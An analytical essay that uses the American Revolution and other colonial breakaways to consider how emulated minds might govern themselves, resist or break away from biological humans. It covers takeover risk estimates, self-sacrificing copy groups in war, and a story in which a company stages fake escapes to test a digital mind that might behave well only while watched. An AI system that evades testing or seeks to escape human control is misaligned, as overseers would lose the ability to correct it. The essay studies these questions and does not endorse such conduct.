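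Colonists in British North America used committees of correspondence to coordinate between towns and between colonies. In November 1772 Boston's town meeting set up a committee to exchange letters with other towns in Massachusetts. The following March, Virginia's assembly proposed that every colonial assembly appoint one, and within about a year most had done so. When Parliament closed the port of Boston in 1774, colonists already had a network they could use to plan a response.

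The Continental Congress met that September and announced a new boycott. It asked voters in every county, city and town to elect a committee that would watch for violations and publish the names of offenders. A merchant who broke the boycott now risked losing his neighbours' business. Many committees later inspected cargoes, organised militia and took over local government.

Governors could dissolve an assembly, but its members still knew one another and how to run a meeting. When Lord Dunmore dissolved Virginia's assembly in May 1774, many of the members walked to a nearby tavern and called for a congress. Dunmore later reported that people obeyed the new committees far better than they ever had the old government. In Massachusetts, Burke said, people had lived in tolerable order for nearly a year without a governor, a council or judges. He admitted that the British had thought colonists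 could disturb authority but not replace it. Now that the colonists had done so, he warned, cautious people would be less afraid of the next struggle.

### Who would run an emulation city

Emulations might acquire institutions of their own without anyone deciding to grant them. Peter McCluskey, commenting on a 2016 post by the economist Bryan Caplan, compared ordinary emulation workers whose human owner checked on them once a day to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The fastest managers might work for subjective millennia between checks. He thought a firm under close human control would change too slowly to compete with firms that gave their managers more freedom or that emulations had founded for themselves.

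Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few dense, hot cities, with biological humans on the margins. Someone would have to divide up power, cooling and space, and settle disputes between firms. In 1751 the governor of North Carolina complained that his colony had waited five years for a ruling from London on a bitter dispute. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than biological humans would experience the same wait if a human committee took 44 hours to decide. They would presumably make a rule of their own in the meantime. If biological humans then ignored the matter for ninety days, the rule would be nearly 250 years old in the emulations' subjective time. Virginia's assembly, the oldest in the colonies, was only 144 years old in 1763.

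Biological humans might still believe they were in charge. Caplan, in a reply to Hanson, compares them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who don't need to assemble cars to control the company. But shareholders control a company because courts enforce their votes. If the judges and police were also emulations, because biological ones were too slow, human owners would depend on them as royal governors depended on colonial assemblies.

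Emulations copied from the same person could also govern themselves as a clan. A discussion on Overcoming Bias suggests that a clan would make sense as a unit of reputation and governance. If one copy cheated a customer, people would have reason to distrust the rest, so the clan would want rules and a way to punish members who broke them. It could then use the same organisation to bargain with biological humans or resist them.

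Other emulations might try to keep clans weak. In a separate post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that modern societies gave up the extra cooperation of strong family clans for flexibility and specialisation, and gained greatly. He expects emulation societies to be wary of strong copy clans for the same reason. This would make a single clan less likely to dominate, but emulations would still be organised, because the firms and cities that kept clans in check would be emulation institutions too.

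### Copies that would die for the group

Shulman's self-sacrificing groups of related emulations would be more tightly united than clans. He calls them superorganisms, by analogy with colonies of social insects. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour. Members would also limit how much they copied themselves, so the group could profit from its improvements without relying on courts to stop piracy. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

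This advantage looks less decisive if, as Hanson also expects, most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task, because ordinary firms might then get much of the same gain. Superorganisms would differ from other employers mainly in having members who have agreed to die for a political cause, which an emulation that accepts deletion at the end of a job has not done.

That willingness would make them dangerous in a break. The colonists' boycott of 1770 failed because merchants put their own profits first. A superorganism's members would not be tempted to defect, and threats to switch some of them off might not frighten the others. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other but loses nine-tenths of its own population in the retaliation. Self-interested people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism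 could replace its lost members once it had built new hardware, so it might see the losses as no worse than routine deletion. Such losses would then give it little reason to prefer a bargain to a war.

The same unity could help enforce a settlement. Shulman proposes that rival superorganisms send joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies from each side, to look for treaty violations. A program whose code everyone could read would protect the team from tampering. All the parties could watch what the team saw, and any member could raise the alarm. Messages home would be short and public, to prevent coded leaks. After each inspection, the team would be reset to a saved state, erasing any military secrets it had picked up.

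Such inspections might make it possible to enforce a cap on the number of emulations, because teams could search for hidden copies. But Shulman designed the scheme for superorganisms, and biological people can't think as fast as emulations or erase their memories on request. They would need emulations they trusted to inspect on their behalf.

### Whether owners could prevent all this

Caplan expects biological humans to avoid the problem by keeping emulations as slaves. He argues that most people would not regard emulations as human, and that the law would follow. Biological humans would at first decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and self-interest would lead them to choose docile people. They could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to learn how much work each could do, then threaten all later copies with terrible pain if they did less. Workers bred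 for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion. Caplan adds in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, that docile slaves are more profitable because owners needn't spend resources frightening them. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humanity.

Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* that total control suits work such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Complex jobs depend on judgement and goodwill, and skilled workers have more chances to sabotage their work, so owners of skilled slaves often let them keep some earnings and make many of their own decisions. He expects most emulation jobs to be complex. He also doubts that employers gain much from docility, since psychologists associate it with neuroticism as well as agreeableness, and neurotic people tend to be less productive.

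Hanson's other objection, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first emulations would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or people killed against their will. This protects emulations less than it seems to because, as Hanson concedes, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole slave sector if the law allowed slavery.

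The history is also less reassuring than Hanson's summary of it. He puts slaves at about 10 percent of the population in the American South, but the 1860 census found that nearly a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some of the summary's claims are wrong, starting with its remarks on how common slaves were. Caplan's own best example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked quickly and well under threat of death. But their first bomb followed an American design that spies had obtained, so their masters could judge progress more easily than in most creative work.

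Even if Caplan is right about ordinary workers, owners would still need managers who could act without orders for subjective years, so they couldn't select those managers purely for docility. Docile workers might also obey a manager who had turned against the owners, since they would be used to doing so. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people had no assemblies and faced savage punishment, but they rebelled in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. Several early leaders had been drivers, whom planters trusted to supervise other enslaved people, or coachmen, whom they trusted to travel. These jobs had given them some of the experience and contacts they needed to organise a revolt.

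Denying self-rule would work best if owners did it from the beginning and gave emulations only simple, short tasks, but the owners would then lose much of the value of having emulations. Even then, an emulation of an adult from a democracy would remember voting, so it would feel the loss of self-government from its first day. Owners who first let emulations govern themselves and later tried to stop them would repeat what Britain did in Massachusetts, where the attempt gave colonists a new motive to resist but left them able to organise. Britain later tried the opposite in Canada, letting ministers who answered to the elected assembly run domestic affairs.

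Caplan criticised Hanson's relatively free emulations, arguing that small risks would add up quickly. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over a calendar year of about a hundred generations would be about 40 percent. In a comment on their debate at Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had meant to put the chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year at 30 percent at most. Caplan's calculation also applies to his own proposal, because owners would have to keep every generation docile, including its managers.

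## Taxation without representation

Colonists put up with royal governors partly because their own assemblies decided what taxes they paid. After 1763, Parliament began to tax them itself. Galiani and Torrens report in *Why Not Taxation and Representation?* (2016) that the Seven Years' War had nearly doubled Britain's national debt, from £75 million to about £130 million. Ministers also wanted to keep an army in America, mainly to guard the frontier with Native Americans, which would cost about £350,000 a year. They planned for British taxpayers to pay the debt and for the colonists to pay only part of the army's cost.

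| Act | What Parliament taxed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar Act, 1764 | Foreign molasses at threepence a gallon (half the old rate, which smugglers had seldom paid) and some other imports | Parliament cut the molasses rate to a penny in 1766. |
| Stamp Act, 1765 | Printed and legal papers, including a penny for a full-sheet newspaper, a shilling for a pack of cards and £10 for a lawyer's licence | Parliament repealed it in 1766. |
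| Townshend Acts, 1767 | Imported glass, lead, paint, paper and tea, with tea at threepence a pound | Parliament repealed all but the tea duty in 1770. |
| Tea Act, 1773 | Nothing new, but Parliament kept the threepence on tea while helping the East India Company to sell it cheaply | Protesters destroyed the company's tea in Boston. |

The sums were tiny by British standards. In 1763 the average person in Britain paid 26 shillings a year in tax, and the average New Englander paid one. Galiani and Torrens also reproduce an index of taxes per head in 1765, with Britain at 100, Ireland at 26 and six American colonies between 2 and 4. Paying for the whole army would have cost the colonists a little over three shillings each. Lake puts the debt at the end of the war at £18 per person in Britain and about 18 shillings per colonist, a twentieth as much.

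Some colonists bore a heavier burden than average. The Stamp Act cost lawyers and printers the most, and they were unusually good at stirring up other people. Colonists also had to pay it in British money, which was scarce in America. But taxes this light can't have ruined many people, and Americans paid far more after independence, when they had a war debt of their own.

### Why a small tax mattered

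Burke thought the size of the tax did not matter. In 1774 he reminded the Commons of John Hampden, a rich landowner who had refused to pay Charles I twenty shillings of a tax that Parliament had not approved. Burke said that twenty shillings would not have ruined Hampden, but paying even half of it, "on the principle it was demanded, would have made him a slave". The following year he argued that every nation has a favourite test of whether it is free. In the ancient republics it was usually the right to choose magistrates, but the English had fought their great struggles for liberty over taxes, and the colonists had inherited that test.

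The colonists also had a practical reason to care about the principle. If they paid a penny because Parliament had a right to it, they would have no good argument against paying a shilling later. A promise to keep taxes low would not have helped much, because no Parliament can bind the next one. This is a large part of what Lake means when he says Britain could not credibly promise to limit its own authority.

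Charles Townshend, the minister behind the duties of 1767, also meant to use the money to pay governors and judges. A small tax on tea and paint would then have ended the assemblies' hold over governors.

### Virtual representation

Thomas Whately, the Treasury official who drafted the Stamp Act, argued in 1765 that Parliament already represented the colonists. They elected no members, but neither did nine-tenths of the people in Britain. Under this theory, called virtual representation, each member of the Commons acted for all British subjects, including those who had no vote. Its supporters pointed out that Manchester and Birmingham had no members and paid the same taxes as everyone else.

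Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, answered that Englishmen without votes had some protection, because a member of Parliament who taxed them also taxed himself and the people who had elected him. Americans lacked this protection, because a tax that applied only in America would cost English voters nothing and save them from paying that money themselves. James Otis of Massachusetts replied more bluntly that if Manchester and Birmingham had no members, they ought to have some.

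Dulany's argument applies wherever legislators can put a burden on people who can't vote and keep the benefit for people who can. Otis's argument was more alarming to the men who controlled Parliament because it gave millions of people in Britain the same grievance as the Americans.

### Why nobody struck a bargain

Giving the colonists seats in Parliament in return for taxes looks like an obvious compromise, and Adam Smith proposed it in 1776. Galiani and Torrens argue that Britain fought an expensive war instead because the landed gentry, who dominated Parliament, feared losing control at home more than losing America. In many boroughs with few voters, local landowners controlled the seats in practice. Followers of the radical John Wilkes in London wanted to abolish such seats and let more people vote. They supported the colonists, and American members of Parliament would have been useful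 allies for them.

Lord North's government could count on about 250 of the 558 members of the Commons, or 45 percent. John Adams thought Americans should have a quarter of the seats. Parliament would have had to add 186 American seats to give them that share, which would have reduced North's supporters to 34 percent of the house.

Galiani and Torrens turn this argument into a model with a colony and two rival groups in the mother country, one of which governs. The colony can sometimes rebel. If its chance of winning is low, the governing group offers nothing. If the chance is moderate, the group makes temporary concessions, such as repealing a tax. If the chance is high, the colony expects to do better by fighting than by accepting concessions that the group could later withdraw. Only permanent seats would then satisfy it, and the governing group has to choose between granting them and fighting.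 It will choose war, even a war it is certain to lose, if

α < (1 − δ)β + δ

Here α is the share of its income the group would keep after admitting the colonists to Parliament, and β is the share of the mother country's output left during a war. The last term, δ, measures patience. If δ is 0.95, income in the next period counts for 95 percent as much as income now.

Suppose a war lasts one year and destroys 30 percent of that year's output. With δ at 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.985, so the gentry would rather fight and lose than accept a reform that permanently cost them more than 1.5 percent of their income. If the war lasts eight years, as the American war did, with the same yearly losses and discount rate, that threshold rises to about 10 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how a ruling group could sensibly choose a war that was bad for the country.

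The politics of the 1770s fit the model fairly well. Wilkes's followers and Lord Chatham's small party favoured giving the colonists seats in Parliament, while the gentry behind North opposed it. The repeals of 1766 and 1770 look like the model's temporary concessions. But the Americans probably would not all have voted with the reformers. Only rich colonists could have afforded years in London, and Lake thinks they might have had more in common with British aristocrats. He thinks the principle of American representation was more dangerous to the gentry than the Americans' votes in Parliament, because small farmers in America helped choose their representatives and small farmers in Britain usually could not.

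A bigger problem for the model, in which a colony always prefers representation to war, is that most colonial leaders did not want seats in Parliament. In 1765 the delegates who met in New York to oppose the Stamp Act declared that the colonists "are not, and from their local circumstances cannot be" represented in the Commons. A few members three thousand miles from home would have lost most votes, and their presence would have made the taxes legitimate. Galiani and Torrens reply that more self-government for the colonies would have encouraged British reformers much as seats would have. In 1778 North's government finally promised not to tax the colonies for revenue, and its envoys offered the states a seat and a voice in Parliament, but Congress refused.

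Mistaken beliefs may explain that refusal better. In *Rationality, Inaccurate Mental Models, and Self-confirming Equilibrium*, De Figueiredo, Rakove and Weingast (2006) note that people often act on a poor understanding of the world. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs, even if some are wrong. The undefined arrangement that Greene describes fits this well. As long as Parliament didn't try to tax the colonists, neither side had reason to notice that they disagreed about who could tax them.

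After 1763 each side could see the other's actions as evidence for its worst suspicions. A colonist might have started out thinking that there was a 10 percent chance that ministers were plotting against American liberty, and that plotters were twice as likely as honest ministers to pass any given unpopular act. He should then have put the chance at 47 percent after the Sugar, Stamp and Townshend Acts, and at 78 percent after the Tea and Coercive Acts. The repeals ought to have reassured him, but Parliament asserted its right to make laws for the colonies on the same day it repealed the Stamp Act.

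A minister in London could reason the same way about the colonists. In 1766 Franklin told the Commons that Americans objected only to internal taxes such as the stamp duty. When Townshend taxed imports instead, the colonists boycotted those too. The men around North already believed that colonists who won one concession would ask for more until they governed themselves, and the boycott seemed to confirm this.

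This account explains the long peace and the sudden break better than Galiani and Torrens do, without assuming a fear of reform in Britain. It also explains why Congress distrusted a generous offer in 1778. Lake objects that it doesn't explain why Britain stayed so stubborn once the disagreement was out in the open. Fear of reform can explain that, so each account may be right about a different stage of the quarrel. But they imply different remedies. An early, frank discussion might have helped if beliefs were the problem, but not if the gentry's interests were, because the gentry would have refused the Americans seats in Parliament even after understanding them perfectly.

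### Taxes and laws that emulations could not vote on

Biological humans who had lost their jobs to emulations might well vote to tax emulations' earnings and live on the proceeds. Dulany's objection would apply exactly to this tax, because the voters would receive all of the money and pay none of it. The tax could also be far heavier than anything Parliament tried in America, where even three shillings a year would have been a small part of most incomes. An emulation that earns 100 and has 20 left after paying for its hardware and power would lose a quarter of that 20 to a 5 percent tax, and a tax of more than 20 percent would leave it unable to pay for the machine it runs on. Employers would probably respond by running fewer copies until wages rose, so some emulations would cease to exist.

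A fixed payment would soon become trivial in an economy that doubled every month, but emulations might still object to it. John Hampden could easily afford the twenty shillings of ship money he refused to pay. Many emulations would also remember learning in school that taxation without representation is tyranny.

Laws on copying, deletion and ownership might anger emulations more than taxes would. A biological legislator could vote to make deletion the penalty for unpaid rent, but could never face that penalty. Englishmen without votes, by contrast, lived under the same criminal law as members of Parliament.

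Someone would probably revive the theory of virtual representation and say that biological voters understand what emulations need, since emulations began as people. Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, gives this some support. He argues that people who expected to become emulations would campaign for emulations' rights while they could still vote, and that few would volunteer for scanning if it made them second-class citizens. He concludes that society must either forbid uploading, at least in effect, or give emulations rights as close to human ones as it can. This would protect emulations well if most voters expected to become emulations one day. But if nearly all emulations were copies of 1,000 people, as Hanson expects, hardly any voters would have that reason to care.

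Biological politicians might also refuse emulations the vote for the reason the gentry refused Americans, even if a bargain would benefit biological humans as a whole. Emulation legislators would side with one biological party against another, and the party that expected to lose would want to keep them out. In the model, however, a mother country that loses the war still keeps all of its own income, and Britain could lose America and remain rich. Biological humans who lost a war to emulations on the same planet might keep very little.

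If the ruling group expects to lose half its income permanently if defeated, on top of the damage in the year of the war, the right-hand side falls from 0.985 to 0.51, with δ at 0.95 and β at 0.7 as before. A group that was certain to lose would then rather give up almost half its income in a political settlement than fight. Biological rulers who understood their position should therefore be much more willing to share power than North was, but the balance could shift so fast that they might not understand it in time.

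### Making emulations safe and treating them well

Biological humans would have a respectable reason to deny emulations the vote, because untested emulations could be dangerous. But Bradley and Saad argue that making them safe would itself wrong them. In their story, a company called OpenMind tests whether Emma would harm humanity. It lets her think she has escaped into the real world, then watches whether she copies herself or tries to kill her enemies. When she makes a bad choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief.

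Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Emma works without pay. She can't vote, own property or sign a contract on her own behalf, and the company discourages her from forming political opinions because they might annoy customers. Most of this treatment is hard to give up because it has some use as a safety measure. For example, an emulation that knows it is being tested may behave well only until the test ends, so the company may learn little from an honest test.

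OpenMind could ask Emma for her consent, but it would mean little unless she knew the truth, and the tests depend on deceiving her. The company could also train her to want nothing more than to serve. Bradley and Saad reply that the training would start before she could agree to it, and that she should be free to reconsider her values afterwards. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. But they argue that even though Emma may not be conscious, a 1 percent chance that her interests matter as much as a person's would be enough to put the burden of justification on the company.

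British ministers could not read colonists' minds or erase their memories. If OpenMind's methods worked perfectly, Emma would have no grievance that she could remember or would want to act on, and the comparison with America would fail. If they worked only partly, emulations might learn what people had done to earlier copies, and would then have a much stronger case than the colonists had. They would also have reason to distrust any later offer, since an emulation whose makers had staged false escapes might mistake a real seat in parliament for another test.

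Bradley and Saad acknowledge that Emma may not be typical. A faithful copy of one trustworthy adult might need far less correction than Emma's averaged mind, and its makers could tell it the truth from the start.

As a step towards representation, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested that a company creating digital minds appoint an officer to defend their interests. Bradley and Saad think this may be necessary but is far from enough, because the company can't ensure that Emma has a voice in the laws and markets of every country where people use her. The colonies' agents and other friends in London played a similar role by lobbying ministers and members of Parliament. According to Galiani and Torrens, these lobbyists were effective before the Stamp Act crisis, but their network had collapsed by the end of the 1760s, after less sympathetic politicians came to power. Without votes, such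 advocates depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office. The company's officer would also depend on it for a salary, which would give the company a means of control, much as colonial assemblies used salaries to control officials.

### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

If biological humans let emulations vote and gave every mind one vote, an emulation could gain votes by copying itself just before an election. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to run an emulation at human speed, and voting takes five minutes. Ten million copies would need a total of about 95 years of running time, which would cost about $950,000, or less than ten cents a vote. If the polls stayed open for twelve hours, each machine could run 144 copies one after another, so about 70,000 machines would be enough, and their owner could delete the copies that evening.

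A minimum voting age would not prevent this. A copy of a forty-year-old remembers forty years of life, and even an emulation that started with no memories would live through eighteen years in less than a week if it ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain. If the law made every copy run for a calendar year before it could vote, the price would rise to $10,000 a vote. But copies with jobs would earn enough to cover that cost, so a large employer could gain millions of loyal voters at no net cost.

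Dearnaley would count the original biological people instead. An emulation would inherit the vote of the person it came from and have to share it with any further copies, and with the original if he or she survived the scan. A million copies would each have a millionth of a vote, so copying would not increase their total voting power.

The table compares these rules, and two others, for a world with five billion biological voters and eight billion emulations copied from 1,000 people.

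| Rule | Emulations' share of the votes or seats |
|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 62% |
| One vote per original person | 0.00002% |
| Seats in proportion to taxes, if emulations pay nine-tenths of them | 90% |
| A fixed fifth of the seats for emulations | 20% |

One vote per mind would let emulations outvote biological humans at the first election. But with one vote per original, eight billion emulations would have about as much influence as a large village, and they could fairly call that taxation without representation. Dearnaley's rule would work much better if most people were scanned and made similar numbers of copies, because emulations would hold most of the votes and no clan would gain from its size. A fixed share of seats would also remove the reward for copying, but biological members could still outvote emulations four to one. The delegates in New York rejected seats in Parliament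 partly because they expected to be outvoted in the same way.

Copies that shared a vote would also need to agree on how to use it. They could hold an election among themselves, or cast fractions of the vote for different candidates. Having such a method would become more important as their lives diverged. After a century of separate experience, a million copies might all still believe they deserved more than one vote but disagree about most other issues.

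Dearnaley applies his rule to moral worth and human rights as well as votes, so a million copies of one person would count as one person. Deleting one copy would then be a very small loss. Bradley and Saad regard a deleted copy of Emma as a distinct person whom the company destroyed. Emulations who shared that view would probably not accept a millionth of a vote as fair.

Someone would also have to count the copies and stop hidden ones from voting. Dearnaley doubts that human institutions could do this, because emulations might think faster than biological humans and improve their own minds. He wants society to forbid most of these advantages or attach conditions to them, such as close supervision or a loss of mental privacy. He would rely on an AI legal system to enforce the conditions, one that reliably served everyone's interests and was at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation.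 Nobody knows how to build such a system, so he thinks uploading people before solving AI alignment is more dangerous than developing AI without uploading anyone.

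## Colonies that stayed loyal and colonies that left

The Stamp Act also applied to Jamaica and Barbados, where planters complained about the tax, paid it and stayed in the empire. Britain had twenty-six colonies in America in 1776, according to the American Revolution Institute's *The American Revolution in the Caribbean*, and only thirteen declared independence. Quebec, Nova Scotia, Jamaica and Bermuda did not, though colonists who stayed loyal often had similar grievances, according to the podcast Historically Thinking.

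Studying only the thirteen colonies that left creates a selection problem, because it can't show how often the same conditions failed to produce a rebellion. For example, all thirteen had elected assemblies, but this is weak evidence that assemblies caused rebellion, because about ten of the thirteen loyal colonies had them too. If the number was ten, then 13 of the 23 colonies with assemblies rebelled, or 57 percent, hardly more than the 50 percent of all colonies that did. The thirteen also acted together through a Congress, so their break is closer to one observation than to thirteen.

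An emulation society could therefore meet every condition found in Virginia, which rebelled, and still stay loyal to humanity, as Barbados did to Britain. Studying the loyal colonies may reveal what would keep it loyal.

### Sugar and soldiers

The historian Andrew O'Shaughnessy compared the West Indies with the mainland colonies in his book *An Empire Divided* (2000). According to Barnes & Noble's description of the book, assemblies in both places tried to take power from their governors, and their politics diverged only after the Stamp Act crisis. In The Spectator (2000), a reviewer reports that the act burdened the West Indies more than the mainland, yet among the islands only St Kitts and Nevis had riots. The reviewer also found that sugar planters differed little in background or social values from the tobacco growers of Virginia and Maryland, who rebelled.

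According to Kirkus Reviews, most historians have explained the islands' loyalty by their exposure to the British navy, their dependence on British buyers and the planters' fear of slave revolts. The review credits O'Shaughnessy with greatly expanding on these reasons. The navy can't be the whole explanation, because the islands were already quieter than the mainland in 1765, when nobody expected a war.

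The British market mattered to planters in Jamaica and Barbados because French planters produced sugar more cheaply. High duties kept foreign sugar out of Britain, so British consumers paid extra and the planters kept the difference. Outside the empire, the islands would have lost this protected market and had to compete with the French. Edward Short, reviewing a newer book by O'Shaughnessy and Trevor Burnard, adds that fear of losing trade also held back the Irish.

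The planters needed soldiers as well as customers. Jamaica had more than 200,000 enslaved people in the 1770s, over ten times its white population. British troops, sailors and local militia had needed months to suppress a large revolt there in 1760. Island assemblies asked for more soldiers and paid extra to support them, while colonists in Massachusetts saw the same army as a threat to their liberty.

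In December 1774 Jamaica's assembly petitioned the king in support of the mainland colonists. It agreed that Parliament had no right to make laws for people it didn't represent, but added that a colony with so few white inhabitants and so many slaves could never have intended to resist Britain.

Many of the islands' richest planters lived in England, and some sat in Parliament, which gave the islands informal representation that Massachusetts lacked. This makes it harder to tell how much of the islands' loyalty came from dependence.

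South Carolina doesn't fit well with the argument that fear of slave revolts kept colonies loyal. Enslaved people outnumbered white colonists there too, by about three to two, yet its planters rebelled. A smaller majority may have seemed manageable, and white farmers in the interior could serve as militia. Virginia's planters also learned that Britain might turn against them when the royal governor, Lord Dunmore, offered freedom in November 1775 to men enslaved by rebels if they would fight for the king. Many white Virginians became keener on independence as a result. An offshoot that depends on protection seems to stay loyal only while it trusts its protector.

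### Nova Scotia's New Englanders

Nova Scotia had perhaps 20,000 settlers in 1775, and more than half came from New England families. They had moved north in the 1760s, many to farms from which Britain had expelled French-speaking Acadians. Nova Scotia still stayed loyal, which suggests that New England's culture was not enough to produce a rebellion.

Some Nova Scotians wanted to join the American rebellion. In November 1776 a few hundred men, including local settlers, besieged Fort Cumberland, but British reinforcements arrived by sea and drove them off. Most other Nova Scotians tried to keep out of the war. Settlers in Yarmouth told the government that nearly all of them had been born in New England, and asked to remain neutral because they could not bear to fight their relatives.

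Nova Scotia was poorly placed to rebel. Its villages were scattered along the coast with few roads between them, and Halifax had a naval base and a garrison whose spending supported local merchants. American privateers then raided the villages, so the rebels lost much of the sympathy they had there.

A governor in Halifax who saw only that the colony stayed quiet might have thought colonists didn't want to rebel when they simply couldn't. Biological humans could make the same mistake about emulations that didn't control the hardware they ran on.

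### When the parent collapses

In 1806 the revolutionary Francisco de Miranda landed on the coast of his native Venezuela with a band of volunteers and a printing press. He waited ten days for an uprising, then left when he heard that royal troops were coming.

Two years later Napoleon invaded Spain and removed its king, Ferdinand VII, leaving Spain's colonies with no clear ruler. Jeremy Adelman argues in *An Age of Imperial Revolutions* (2008) that the invasion produced declarations of loyalty and few calls for independence. Most of the quarrelling was over how to hold the empire together without a king. This suggests that the colonies had not just been waiting for Spain to weaken.

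Spain's interim government announced that its American lands were "not colonies, but an essential and integral part of the Monarchy" and invited them to elect delegates to a new assembly. Once the Americans arrived, the Spanish delegates found ways to limit the number of American seats, so colonists could see from the seat count that they lacked the equal status Spain had claimed for them.

Loyalists still held most of Spanish America in 1814, and Simón Bolívar had nearly given up by 1815. After Ferdinand regained his throne, he annulled the new constitution and tried to rule as an absolute king. Colonists who had hoped for self-government within the empire had to choose between obeying him and leaving the empire. Civil war spread, the army in Spain revolted in 1820, and most of the mainland was independent within a few years. Adelman argues that these civil wars led to independence, whereas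 in the usual account the desire for independence started the wars.

According to an older view, which many national holidays still reflect, the early professions of loyalty to Ferdinand hid a wish for independence. Caracas did declare independence in 1811, well before Ferdinand returned, but Adelman regards it as an exception and points out that loyalists defeated it. His account is hard to test, because people who wanted independence had good reasons to hide it. But it explains why the largest movements for independence succeeded after 1815, when Spain was trying to reassert control, rather than in 1808.

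Brazil first gained home rule without having to demand it. When the French invaded Portugal in 1807, the royal court sailed to Rio de Janeiro and governed the empire from there. One of its ministers, Rodrigo de Souza Coutinho, had already observed that Portugal depended on Brazil far more than Brazil did on Portugal. After a revolution in Portugal in 1820, a new assembly in Lisbon called the king home and tried to take back the powers Brazil had gained. Brazil's ruling class rallied behind the king's son Pedro, who declared independence in 1822 and became emperor. The ruling class kept both the monarchy and slavery.

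Brazil's war of independence was small compared with those in Spanish America. *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, an encyclopedia article, says Brazil became independent without a fight, largely because it was several times richer and more populous than Portugal. But Portuguese troops held out in Bahia until July 1823, and Brazil's population was probably only somewhat larger than Portugal's.

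These cases suggest that a break between emulations and humanity could begin with a failure among biological humans, such as a coup, a war or a disputed election that left emulations unsure whose orders were lawful. Ferdinand was Napoleon's captive for nearly six years. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than biological humans would experience that much time in about two days. If the human authorities were out of contact for that long, even emulations that wanted to stay loyal would have to set up some government of their own. The greater danger might come when biological officials returned and ordered them to dismantle it.

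### Settlers who left to keep power over others

In 1965 Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) had about 220,000 white people, roughly a twentieth of its population, and they controlled its parliament. Britain had largely dismantled its African empire since 1957, as Watts describes in *The 'Wind of Change'*, but would not give Rhodesia independence without progress towards majority rule. On 11 November the white government declared independence anyway, in a document modelled on the American one.

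Settler minorities generally opposed decolonisation after 1945 because it would end their privileged position, according to the same encyclopedia article. Rhodesia's settlers tried to prevent it by breaking from Britain first. Britain imposed sanctions but sent no army, and South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique helped the new state trade. White rule lasted until 1979, when a long guerrilla war and pressure from abroad forced a settlement.

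Rhodesia lacked most of the conditions that led the American colonies to leave. A minister in London could telephone its capital, and Britain did not tax the settlers. Many of them had emigrated from Britain since 1945, so their culture had had little time to diverge. They did have long experience of self-government, but the immediate cause of the break was a change in Britain, whose leaders no longer accepted rule by a small white minority.

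Emulations might break away for a similarly bad reason. Suppose rich clans owned large numbers of other emulations, and biological legislators decided to free those emulations. The clans could then declare independence to keep their slaves, while claiming to do it for self-government. Biological humans would be wrong to assume that the rebels spoke for all emulations.

### Kinship in the ancient Mediterranean

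Greek colonies are more useful for judging whether kinship prevents war than for judging what happens when a parent city tries to rule, because they usually governed themselves from the start. Corinth founded Corcyra, on the island now called Corfu, in the eighth century BC. In the first book of his history, Thucydides reports that Corcyra had grown as rich as the wealthiest Greek cities and no longer gave Corinth the customary honours at festivals. In 435 BC the two cities fought over Epidamnus, a colony that Corcyra had settled with its own people under a Corinthian leader. Corcyra won the first sea battle and then asked Athens for an alliance.

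In Thucydides, Corcyra's envoys tell the Athenians that colonists leave home to be the equals of those who stay, and that a colony honours its parent only while the parent treats it well. The Corinthians reply that their other colonies are fond of them, so if only Corcyra is unhappy, the fault is probably Corcyra's. They use the loyal colonies as a comparison group, though they chose evidence that favoured their own case.

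Herodotus tells a happier story in his third book. Around 525 BC the Persian king Cambyses ordered his fleet to attack Carthage, which Phoenicians from Tyre had founded. The Phoenicians in the fleet refused, because they had sworn oaths to the Carthaginians and thought it would be wrong to make war on their own children. Cambyses couldn't attack without their ships, so he gave up the plan.

Herodotus wrote decades later, and the Phoenicians may also have had commercial reasons. But if the story is true, a sense of kinship lasted for centuries after the colony was founded. It restrained the parent from attacking its offshoot, whereas the hope for emulations is that kinship would restrain the offshoot. The Phoenicians could also refuse safely, because Cambyses needed them too much to punish them.

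### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases on the six conditions from the American Revolution. "Dependence" means how much an offshoot relied on its parent for protection or markets shortly before it chose to leave or stay. The entries are rough judgements, and historians would dispute several of them.

| Case | Delay | Cultural drift | Rapid growth | Economic conflict | Self-government | Taxes without a vote | Dependence | Outcome |
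|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen colonies, 1775 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Low after 1763 | Left by war |
| British West Indies, 1775 | Yes | Little | No, among whites | Little | Yes | Yes | High | Stayed |
| Nova Scotia, 1775 | Yes | As in New England | Yes | Little | Some | Yes | High | Stayed |
| Spanish America, 1808 | Yes | Some | Some | Yes | Little | Yes | Some | Left by war after the monarchy collapsed |
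| Brazil, 1822 | Yes | Some | Yes | Some | Yes, since 1808 | Little | Low | Left after a small war |
| Rhodesia, 1965 | No | Little | Some | Little | Yes | No | Low | Left without fighting Britain |
| Corcyra, 435 BC | Little | Some | Yes | Yes | Full | No | None | Fought its parent |
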